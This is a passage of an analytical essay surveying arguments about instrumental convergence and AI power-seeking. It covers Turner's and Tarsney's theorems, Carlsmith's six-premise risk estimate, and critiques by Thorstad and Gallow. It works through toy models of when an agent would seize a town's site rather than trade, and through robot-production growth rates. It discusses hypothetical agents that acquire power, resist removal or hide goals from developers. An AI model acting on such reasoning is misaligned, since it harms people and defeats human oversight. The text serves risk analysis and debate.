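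The same method works on the factory example. Suppose we split the workshop outcome into 100 outcomes, one for each colour the agent could paint the walls, and give each its own random reward. The agent now needs the factory to reach the best outcome only 2 times in 102, even though the factory itself hasn't changed.

The natural reply, which I think is right, is that wall colours matter to very few goals, while the things a factory can make matter to many. So the informal point that factories are useful still holds. But this reply relies on knowing something about which differences agents care about, and the count was supposed to work without that knowledge. The two-in-three figure therefore depends on how we describe the outcomes, and we shouldn't read it as an estimate of what a real system would do.

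### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real systems rarely find the optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require them to find it. The paper uses the example of Pac-Man, with three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, the player survives and eats a cherry, or the player survives and eats an apple. If we assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in every possible order, the player survives in the highest-utility ending in four of the six orders, the same proportion as for the factory.

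They then replace the optimal player with any decision procedure that takes some setting as input, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose we can rearrange each setting that leads to death into $n$ settings that lead to survival, and that no two rearrangements ever produce the same setting. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the example above, $n$ is 2.

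The procedure doesn't have to be intelligent. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. A player that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has five possible first actions. If the player greedily picks the first action with the highest reward, at least four times as many reward settings favour one of the other four actions as favour moving down. However, the same is true of jumping or any other single action. Such a count is a result about power only when the agent can reach the larger set of outcomes by staying alive or gaining some ability, as in Pac-Man.

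Turner and Tadepalli distinguish reward from goals. Rewards change a system's internal settings during training, but the trained system need not want reward or whatever the reward was meant to measure. They apply retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the system it produces. They speculate that different rewards would give a capable system different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most settings of the reward function would produce systems that seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

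In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) also study trained agents, building on the model by Turner and colleagues. Thorstad groups the paper with results that support the claim that agents keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but not the claim that they pursue power itself. Tarsney notes that this group of theorems assumes an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or one that training has pushed towards doing so.

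Even if the theorems carry over to trained systems, developers don't choose reward functions at random. Thorstad makes this point under the name "motivational inertness". An agent that gives the workshop outcome a 10 keeps its workshop, even though four of the six possible orderings favour the factory. In Thorstad's own example, he could help an old lady across the street or rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of reassigning his values among them favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn rather than from random assignment.

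Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They say that a count over all reassignments is a reasonable guide only if we have no other information, but that we do know designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on training. Suppose that with probability $q$ training gives the agent the intended goal, which favours keeping the workshop, and that otherwise the three rewards land in a random order. The chance that the agent prefers the factory is then

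$$\frac{2}{3}(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 0.9, this is about 7%, so a developer who trains fifteen such agents should expect about one of them to prefer the factory. But the theorems don't give a value for $q$ or establish that failed training would make the rewards random. A failed attempt might instead leave the agent with a goal very close to the intended one.

The calculation also assumes that the intended goal favours the workshop, which often won't be true. A company that asks for a billion paperclips has given its agent a goal that favours a factory, and perfect training will preserve that goal. We can then predict from the order alone that the agent will build a factory, without counting other goals it might have had.

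### Options that expand in every direction

Tarsney wanted a result that doesn't depend on the details of reinforcement learning. His agent faces a decision tree, a diagram whose branches are either the agent's choices or chance events. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A strategy gives each outcome some probability, and he calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Roughly, an agent is more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

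Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goal with a random utility function, whose distribution must meet three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must leave the probability unchanged, so that no outcome gets special treatment. The distribution can't rule out any range of utility functions. And the chance that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero, since such an agent would have no goals. Tarsney makes no other assumptions about the distribution, so the utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

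Suppose the outcomes are paperclips, umbrellas and chairs. Without extra money, the agent can choose any lottery that gives each outcome at least a 20% chance; with the money, that minimum falls to 10%. An agent that wants paperclips can therefore raise their chance from 60% to 80%, and an agent that wants umbrellas or chairs gains just as much. The money expands the set of lotteries in every direction, and Tarsney proves that a random agent chooses such an expansion with probability 1.

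The proof starts with the best lottery the agent can get without the money. Because the larger set surrounds the smaller one, the agent can use the money to move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This improves the lottery for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others.

Such an agent will also take a risk to get the money. If it values paperclips at 1 and everything else at 0, the money raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8, so it should accept up to a 25% chance of ending up with nothing (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). If it values paperclips and umbrellas equally and dislikes only chairs, the money raises its expected utility from 0.8 to 0.9, so it should accept only up to about an 11% chance.

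I think this theorem is the most likely of these to apply to trained systems. It holds for every utility function that isn't constant, so it doesn't matter whether training picks goals at random, and counting wall colours can't change the result. The objections about shuffled values don't apply either. Its relevance depends instead on whether money or computing power expands an agent's options in every direction.

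Tarsney cautions that treating money, energy or computing power as useful for any end "involves quite a bit of idealization", and that real options will rarely if ever be useful for every end, because most choices rule something out. Earning money takes time, which an agent with an 80-day deadline may not have. If the agent cares whether it has stolen anything, stealing money puts the outcome "paperclips without theft" out of reach, even if it makes others possible.

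Tarsney also points out that an agent with preferences about its own actions might dislike seeking power, and then no theorem can guarantee that it will seek power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it, so agents could still tend to seek power overall. But we usually know something about a trained system, and its developers have an obvious reason to train it to dislike seeking power.

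### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney's other results are weaker. If a choice adds lotteries without expanding the set in every direction, a random agent is more likely than not to take it, but not certain to. For example, an agent that only wants chairs has no use for a machine that only improves its chances of making paperclips. Tarsney also compares sets after relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, and here a larger set may not attract more agents.

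In his example, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries:

- 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C
- 1/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 for C

If we swap the labels A and B, the only lottery available above becomes the first one available below, and going down also offers an extra lottery. But C has the same probability in every lottery, so agents that prefer A to B go up and agents that prefer B to A go down. A random agent is equally likely to be either. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would go down without it. Tarsney's proof that the larger set attracts more than half of random agents requires it to extend the relabelled smaller set in every direction, and even then some agents will choose the smaller set.

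This is consistent with the two-in-three result. In that case, either outcome that the factory made possible could be an agent's best one, so the second outcome led more agents to choose the factory. Expanding a factory only to make more of the same product may not lead any more agents to choose it.

Many pairs of options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can buy either a security system or a specialised factory. The security system lets it rule out one outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. The factory lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a 25% chance, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 has an expected utility of 1 with the security system and about 0.92 with the factory. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 has an expected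 utility of about 0.11 with the security system and 0.25 with the factory.

Agents that are easy to please prefer protection from the worst outcomes to a better chance at the best ones, and agents that are hard to please prefer the reverse. Tarsney uses a choice of this form to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents prefer. To predict which option agents are more likely to choose, we need to know something about how their utilities are distributed, which for a real system means knowing something about its training.

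### When near-absolute power is within reach

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than having absolute power, however easy or hard its goals are to satisfy. Real agents will probably never have it, but expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty can do nearly as well.

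How much risk an agent would take to gain power depends on what it can expect without trying. Suppose near-absolute power has an expected utility of 0.99 and a failed attempt leaves the agent with 0. An agent that can expect 0.6 without trying should accept up to about a 39% chance of failure, while one that can expect 0.95 should accept only about 4%. Giving an agent a good alternative therefore makes a bid for power less attractive, even if its goal stays the same.

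An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But if the friends want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't block that choice. Tarsney leaves open exactly when gaining power requires taking it from others.

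He also does not argue that actual AI systems will have random or nearly random goals, and he allows that they may predictably have no desire for power. His results are most informative about an agent with superhuman abilities and a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If future agents instead live among many strong rivals, as people do now, seeking power will usually be risky and will close off other things they might want. In that case, he thinks, knowing that power is useful for most goals may be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

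## Whether useful resources would in fact be pursued, and how far

The claim that resources are useful covers what an agent could do with them once it had them, but not what it would have to give up to get them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that a billion dollars might help him with his goals, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to infer that an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, agrees that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but adds that most of them would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

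Both are right, but they involve different drawbacks to getting the money. Some defenders of instrumental convergence have told Gallow that these drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence. He replies that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so the claim already assumes something about the agent's desires. His reply works well for dishonesty, which some agents would mind and others wouldn't, but less well for a risk of failure, which a more capable agent can reduce whatever it wants.

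### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand reasonably well what would follow from gaining power over people. He divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the previous ones are true.

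| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Where acquisition enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | It doesn't |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | It doesn't |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive | 40% | Resources are useful for many goals, including flawed ones |
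| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than \$1 trillion of damage | 65% | Systems try to get money, computing power or factories |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | They succeed, and nobody reverses it |
| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | It doesn't |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford collection, and kept the six premises.

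Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence starts from a system that already has something wrong with its goals. Suppose designers want a system to send electricity to two towns, but in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. That may do a lot of harm, but the system isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out how to supply town A better, or resisted people who tried to remove it from the grid. Carlsmith expects flawed goals to lead to power-seeking by default in a system that plans ahead and understands its situation, because power helps with nearly any objective.

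Carlsmith calls this an empirical claim and describes how it could be false. Training might teach a system never to consider plans that involve unintended power-seeking, even if it still misbehaves in other ways. He thinks this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to plan with an accurate picture of the world while consistently overlooking some of the plans that work best. Similarly, most people rarely consider murder, but he points out that murder rarely serves their goals anyway, and he expects people to consider it more often when it does.

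As early evidence, Carlsmith cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI rewarded agents only for staying hidden or for finding the others. The agents learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. This shows that agents can learn to acquire resources without being directly rewarded for it, but it provides little evidence about whether training can remove the tendency, since nobody was trying to remove it.

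### Agents with many values

Thorstad objects mainly to the premise that deployed systems would seek power. He says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and an artificial agent could likewise have other values that hold it back. He argues that anyone defending Carlsmith's conclusion has to show that AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in exchange for power.

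In reply to people who point to human restraint, Carlsmith notes that most humans live among others who are roughly as capable as they are, and face laws and social pressure. He thinks almost all of them would seek more power in some circumstances, especially if they could get it and keep it without losing much. This weakens the evidence from how people ordinarily behave. Very few people have ever been able to take over a country at little risk, so we know less than we might think about how many would decline. Carlsmith's reply doesn't fully answer Thorstad, though, whose example removes the risk of getting caught.

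Another objection is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and AI systems will have a different history. Carlsmith answers that his argument relies on power being useful to any planner, not on AI systems resembling humans. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately try to create systems that don't seek power, and that this may not be very hard.

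Having many values doesn't by itself restrain an agent from acquiring resources. An agent that wants paperclips, umbrellas and chairs has three uses for a factory. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because some of his values count against it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training would leave a powerful system with strange preferences that its developers didn't choose. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar that they now satisfy with sucralose. Such a system might have as many values as Thorstad without having any that count against robbing the bank.

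### How badly a goal has to go wrong

Thorstad also criticises what he calls the argument from misalignment, which he finds in Carlsmith, in a 2024 paper by Leonard Dung and in a chapter by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. The argument is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree. But these writers define "misaligned" very broadly. Ngo and Bales apply it to any goal that is undesirable from a human perspective, and Dung to any model whose goals don't correspond to what its designers want. Thorstad points out that, by these standards, a system is misaligned if it places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. We can easily believe that developers will deploy systems like that, but that is no reason to expect the systems to overthrow anyone.

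He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", the agent values something else so strongly that an amount it could achieve outweighs that harm.

Swamping can be hard to notice in advance. Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a trillion. If taking over would gain it at most a billion extra paperclips, the loss is a thousand times the gain, so it leaves people alone. Later it has robots that could make a quadrillion paperclips from the same land, and taking over would gain it a thousand times what it would lose. The agent's values haven't changed, and developers who tested it earlier would have seen an agent that respected people. The example assumes that each extra paperclip is worth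 as much to the agent as the last, since an agent that wanted only a billion would gain nothing from making more.

Defenders of the argument cite examples of training that went wrong. Developers sometimes reward something that only resembles what they want. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that this happens, but notes that many examples come from very simple systems and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs.

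Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that language-model agents are less prone to these errors. A user states the goal in ordinary language, and the model that interprets it has learned from a huge amount of text what people usually mean and what they object to. Thorstad tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. He asked what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It replied that it would not, because the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

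Carlsmith's 2021 report already contains a reply to this kind of evidence. He expected advanced systems to understand what people want, because that understanding probably comes with greater capability. He thought the difficulty was getting them to pursue those things for their own sake. Suppose developers train agents to get bananas in an environment full of people. The agents may learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever people give them bananas for it, while caring only about bananas.

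We would expect GPT-4o's refusal from a system that cares about patients, but also from one that has merely learned which answer people approve of. Ngo and Bales add that a system with goals its developers would reject may have an incentive to hide them. Still, the case for language-model agents is stronger than the banana example suggests, because they use their understanding of people to decide what the user's instruction asks for, while the banana agents' understanding of people is separate from their goal. How much this helps depends on the model's other training. If developers also reward the model for finishing tasks, it can learn to finish them in ways the user would have forbidden.

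If a reader accepted Thorstad's objections and lowered Carlsmith's 65% for power-seeking to 10%, leaving his other figures unchanged, the overall estimate would fall from about 5% to less than 1%.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow grants an assumption that many critics reject, that an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks what such an agent, whom he calls Sia, would choose. If she has $n$ options and we know nothing that favours any of them, each has a $1/n$ probability of being chosen. Gallow counts an option as convergent if its probability is higher than that. This is a weak requirement, since an option out of ten would meet it with a probability of 11%.

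Gallow concludes that acquiring resources doesn't generally pass even this test. Sia might want to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would only delay her. More generally, whenever two options have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. Gallow doesn't think this refutes instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what is likely. When he turns to probabilities, he finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards options that offer more choices later.

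A simple example shows how the bias against chance arises. Suppose Sia has three options. One leads to a certain outcome, and each of the others is a coin flip between two further outcomes. Her utility for each of the five outcomes is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The value of a coin flip is the average of two draws, which tends to be less extreme than a single draw. The certain outcome is therefore more likely than either coin flip to be the best of the three options, and also more likely to be the worst. Sia picks it about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%. If there is only one coin flip, the bias disappears and she picks each option half the time.

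This bias can work against the bias towards more choices. Suppose Sia can either keep a workshop, which leads to one certain outcome, or build a factory, which lets her choose between two options. If each option also leads to a certain outcome, she builds the factory two times in three, as in the table of shuffled rewards. If each option is instead a coin flip between two outcomes, she builds it about 63% of the time, and if each is an even lottery over a hundred outcomes, only about 52%. When a commenter asked about a particular decision, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

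An agent can gain resources and still have fewer choices. A company that spends all its cash on a paperclip plant gains productive capacity, but can do fewer things next. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

The weakest part of Gallow's case is how he draws Sia's desires. If her utilities for different outcomes are independent, we can't infer from her liking a world with a thousand paperclips whether she would like one with a thousand and one. Most goals people would give an agent aren't like this. An agent that wants paperclips, digits of pi or healthy patients usually wants more of the same thing, and greater capacity often helps it get more. Gallow invites critics to say which distribution he should use instead. Tarsney's theorem about options that expand in every direction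 partly meets this challenge, because it doesn't require independence. But a real system's goals come from its training and instructions, and neither philosopher claims to know what distribution those produce.

The bias towards keeping one's desires matters for long building projects. Building for three years and producing in the fourth makes sense only if the agent expects to have the same goal in the fourth. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they're right, an agent could abandon its goal halfway through the building without being irrational. We might still expect it to finish, because developers want agents that finish what they start.

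### A reason to acquire and the best thing to do

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions what it means, in Bostrom's argument, for resources to promote a goal. He reconstructs the argument as follows. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme levels of physical resources would promote almost any goal. So almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them.

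Sharadin accepts that an agent has reason to do what promotes its goals, but argues that the rest of the argument depends on what it means to promote a goal. He considers accounts on which an action promotes a goal by making success more probable, and accounts on which it does so by fitting the goal. He thinks both kinds of account undermine Bostrom's conclusion.

An account based on probability needs care because an action makes success more probable only in comparison with some alternative. Consider again the agent that has a 5% chance of making its billion paperclips if it bends wire straight away and a 60% chance if it first raises money honestly. Suppose seizing a steelworks would give it a 30% chance, since the police would probably stop it. Seizing the steelworks makes success more likely than bending wire does, but less likely than raising money does. We could say the agent has a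 reason to seize the steelworks, but it would be a mistake to predict that it will.

A defender can avoid the problem by dropping the idea of promotion and predicting that the agent will take the option with the highest expected utility, which here is raising money. But the defender then has to show that acquiring extreme levels of resources would be the agent's best option. Showing that resources are useful isn't enough, because the best option also depends on how the agent could get them and who would try to stop it.

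### Buying, renting and trading

Carlsmith notes that a misaligned agent's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services. Stealing factories would be hard to hide, since a modern chip factory, for example, costs billions of dollars and people would notice if someone took it over.

The economic case for peaceful acquisition starts with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose an agent and a town both want machines, and each machine needs one frame and one motor. The agent can make 60 parts a day, in any mix of frames and motors. The town can make 20 frames or 5 motors a day, or a mix in between.

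Without trade, the agent makes 30 machines a day and the town makes 4. But in the time it takes to make one motor, the town could make four frames and the agent only one, so both gain by trading three frames for one motor. The town makes only frames, trades 15 of its 20 for 5 motors, and builds 5 machines. The agent makes 20 frames and 40 motors, and after the exchange it has 35 of each. The agent now makes five more machines a day than it did alone, and the town makes one more.

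The agent benefits from earning resources only if it can keep them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with no rights would be in something like a prisoner's dilemma with humans. People can switch such a system off or take what it has made, and it can attack them, so each side has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Both sides could then expect many small, profitable trades, which they would lose if they fought.

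In essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett similarly expects AI agents whose goals differ from ours to have good reason to compromise and work within the law, since wars are costly and risky. An agent might also have to deal with other AI systems with different goals. Carlsmith agrees that these systems could oppose the agent, but notes that they might also cooperate with it.

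### When taking pays more

Now suppose the agent could seize the town's site, with its land and electricity, and use it to make 20 more machines a day. If it tries and fails, it loses everything.

| What happens | Agent's machines per day | Town's machines per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No contact | 30 | 4 |
| They trade | 35 | 5 |
| The agent seizes the site | 50 | 0 |
| The agent tries and fails | 0 | 4 |

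If seizure were free and certain to work, an agent that cared only about machines would choose it, because 50 is more than 35. If seizure succeeds with probability $p$ and has a one-off cost of $C$ machines, then over $T$ days the agent does better by trying it when

$$50pT - C > 35T, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 0.7 + \frac{C}{50T}.$$

If fighting would destroy 5,000 machines and the agent plans 1,000 days ahead, it needs an 80% chance of success to justify fighting. If it plans 10,000 days ahead, it needs 71%. The damage matters less over longer periods, but the required chance never falls below 70%.

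The threshold also depends on how well the agent does by trading. If people confiscate 15 of its 35 machines each day, it has only 20 to lose, and the threshold without losses from fighting falls from 70% to 40%. This is a simple version of the argument that giving AI systems property rights would give them more to lose, even if it didn't make them any kinder.

Making the agent a hundred times as productive weakens the case for trade. Working alone, it now makes 3,000 machines a day. The town still has only 20 frames to offer, so trade at the same price raises this to 3,005, a gain of less than 0.2%, compared with 17% before. The town's site would add 2,000 machines a day. Seizing it would need about a 60% chance of success to be better than trading, even with no other drawbacks, but an agent that productive would probably also be better at seizing things.

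Sharadin mentions an argument of Kant's that depends on the same condition. On a common reading, Kant held that agents with limited bodies and minds will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and so have a reason to want a world where people help one another. An agent that rarely needs help has much less reason to want such a world.

In a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage shows both sides do better by trading than by not trading, but not that the stronger side does better by trading than by taking what the weaker side has. He also answers a version of Tipler's argument that resources are too abundant for powerful agents to bother with ours. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods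 billionaire, is about \$77, and Yudkowsky notes that Arnault won't give you \$77 just because you ask.

Arnault probably wouldn't kill anyone for \$77, though, and he wouldn't need to be especially kind to refrain. If an agent gives up so little by sparing the Earth, even a very slight concern for people could be enough to make it do so. It would have to care about actual people and what they want, not something that merely resembled this during training. The argument about sunlight therefore depends on what training would make an agent care about, which Thorstad and Yudkowsky dispute. The agent would also give up much more by sparing the Earth early on, when it has no factories in space and the Earth holds nearly everything it can use.

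### What people could lose without a theft

An agent that wants the town's site can also offer to rent it. Suppose it pays 10 machines a day. The town gets twice as much as it did from trading parts, and the agent keeps 40 of the 50 machines it can make with the site. Both prefer this to the earlier trade, and the agent would now prefer seizure only if its chance of success were above 80%.

But after some years the town may have no workshops and nobody who knows how to make a frame. Its income then depends on a court being able to force the agent to pay. If the agent becomes too powerful for the court, it can stop paying and keep all 50 machines without attacking anyone. The town could end up permanently dependent on an agent it can't control, even though the agent acquired the site lawfully and the town agreed to every step.

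Competition among many AI agents wouldn't necessarily prevent them from taking resources from humans. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have very little power compared with humans, even though no single human or institution rules the world. AI agents might likewise respect one another's property, because each can defend its own, but stop respecting ours.

### What each side has to assume

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) gives three conditions for serious concern. The agent must be able to plan strategically, care about long-term outcomes, and have incentives that make seeking power its most rational choice. He thinks the first two will probably hold by default. The third depends partly on how easily the agent could take over and how well people can control it.

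The claim that an agent would pursue useful resources requires much less than this. Gallow's milk delivery example shows that some agents wouldn't bother to gather resources, but an agent with a budget, a large order and plenty of time usually has something worth buying.

Defenders of the catastrophe claim have to assume that the agent would gain far more by taking control than it could get lawfully, that nothing it values outweighs this gain, and that it is likely enough to succeed. Or they can assume that lawful acquisition goes so far that people can no longer reverse it. Thorstad's version of the claim also says that a wide range of agents would seek that much power. Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking mentions only some deployed systems, so it could be true even if most agents were harmless. But if only a few agents seek power, the others can help people stop them, which makes it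 harder to defend his premise that power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone.

Sceptics can accept that resources are useful to almost any agent and still doubt that a capable AI would disempower people to get them. They need to assume either that training reliably gives agents a value that counts against disempowering people, or that people and other AI systems will remain strong enough that trying isn't worth the risk. The first assumption has to hold even when the agent has far more to gain, such as a quadrillion paperclips instead of a billion for an agent that wants paperclips. The second has to hold as the agent's productive capacity grows, so it depends partly on how quickly factories and robots can multiply.

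## How fast factories and robots could multiply

The workshop that doubles every 60 days is hypothetical, and no real factory copies itself. A car plant makes cars from steel, glass and electricity that other plants produce, and people run all of these plants. To estimate the growth rate that matters to an agent, we therefore have to ask how quickly the whole chain of industries could build a second one.

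### When an industry copies itself

A simple model economy contains only robots and workstations, and each station needs one robot to run it. In a year, a robot at a station can make either two robots or one station. If every robot makes robots, most of the new ones will have no station to work at. Growth is fastest when each robot and its station spend a third of the year making robots and the rest making stations, which yields two thirds of a robot and two thirds of a station. At that rate, the economy doubles in just over a year. If robots were ten times easier to make, doubling would still take almost nine months, because nearly all the work would then go into making stations.

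If factories need human workers, an economy can keep building them but will soon have nobody to run the new ones. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) describe three stages in overcoming this limit. First, AI systems direct human workers, making them more productive. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, AI-directed robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories together copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. Finally, very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows.

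A tenfold rise over three years is a doubling every 11 months, about as fast as the robot stage. But that growth can't continue, because the number of people to direct is limited. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also discuss a case for weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources would set. Nothing in industry today comes close to that speed, and nobody has built the machines that the last stage assumes.

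The yearly figure has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, does the robots-and-stations calculation for the whole United States. He uses government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it holds. He assumes that AI can do all the human work, including operating robots, and that production methods otherwise stay the same. Using a method of John von Neumann's, he finds that such an economy, growing as fast as it could, would double its output roughly once a year. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost barely changes the doubling time.

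The automated economy Binder describes would grow fast mainly because it would reinvest much of its output. He notes that people now consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment because there would be no workers for extra factories. If an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months.

He also finds that construction delays lengthen the doubling time, though it stays well under two years. A simple formula shows why the effect is moderate. Let $a$ be the growth rate if new plants worked as soon as the economy paid for them, and let $\tau$ be the time it takes to build one. Today's new plants come from the output of $\tau$ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of $e^{-g\tau}$, so

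$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}.$$

An economy that would double every year without construction delays would take about 19 months to double if construction took one year, and 24 months if it took two.

All these figures apply to an economy that already consists of robots and automated plants. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double and electricity generation about four years.

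### What a robot costs and how soon it pays

Binder also gives a much shorter number. If a robot costs \$30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour at \$30 an hour, it saves

$$30 \times 24 \times 7 = \$5{,}040$$

a week and pays for itself in six weeks. This counts every hour of the week. A robot that replaces one person on a 40-hour week takes 25 weeks, and electricity, repairs and computing lengthen both figures.

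The six-week payback time indicates how much people would want robots, not how quickly the number of robots could double. An owner could afford a second robot after six weeks only while people still earn \$30 an hour, and could get one only if the factories and power stations needed to make it had already been built.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) starts with a humanoid robot that costs \$100,000 when the world makes perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes that costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar energy. A thousandfold increase in production is ten doublings, which brings the cost down to about \$10,000. If the robot then works day and night for three years, the hardware costs about \$0.40 an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds \$0.03. Running the AI might cost \$10 an hour at first, but he expects this to become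 negligible within six years.

Recent prices suggest a slower decline. According to figures from the market researcher IDC in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor*, humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were 432% higher than a year before, or about 2.4 doublings, while the average price fell from \$37,000 to \$29,600. At that rate of about 9% per doubling, Todd's robot would still cost about \$39,000 after ten doublings. The evidence is weak, because a price isn't a production cost and buyers may have moved to different models, but 9% is within the range of 5% to 40% that Todd mentions across industries.

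To estimate how many robots the world could make, Todd supposes that car factories switch to robots, much as they switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. A robot weighs about 80 kg. If half the capacity survives the conversion, the factories can make

$$\frac{0.5 \times 135 \text{ billion}}{80} \approx 840 \text{ million}$$

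robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion and thinks might take less than five years. Without the car factories, he calculates, production that doubles every year would need 17 years to get from 10,000 to a billion, though he guesses that superintelligent help could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones.

Todd's estimate assumes that a kilogram of robot is only twice as hard to make as a kilogram of car. The parts inside a robot make this doubtful. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) identify the tightest constraint as high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into force at a joint. The world makes about 3 million reducers of the planetary type a year and a humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else buys any. Todd's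 billion robots would need 6 billion, or 2,000 times current annual output. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could plausibly raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

### How many robots there are

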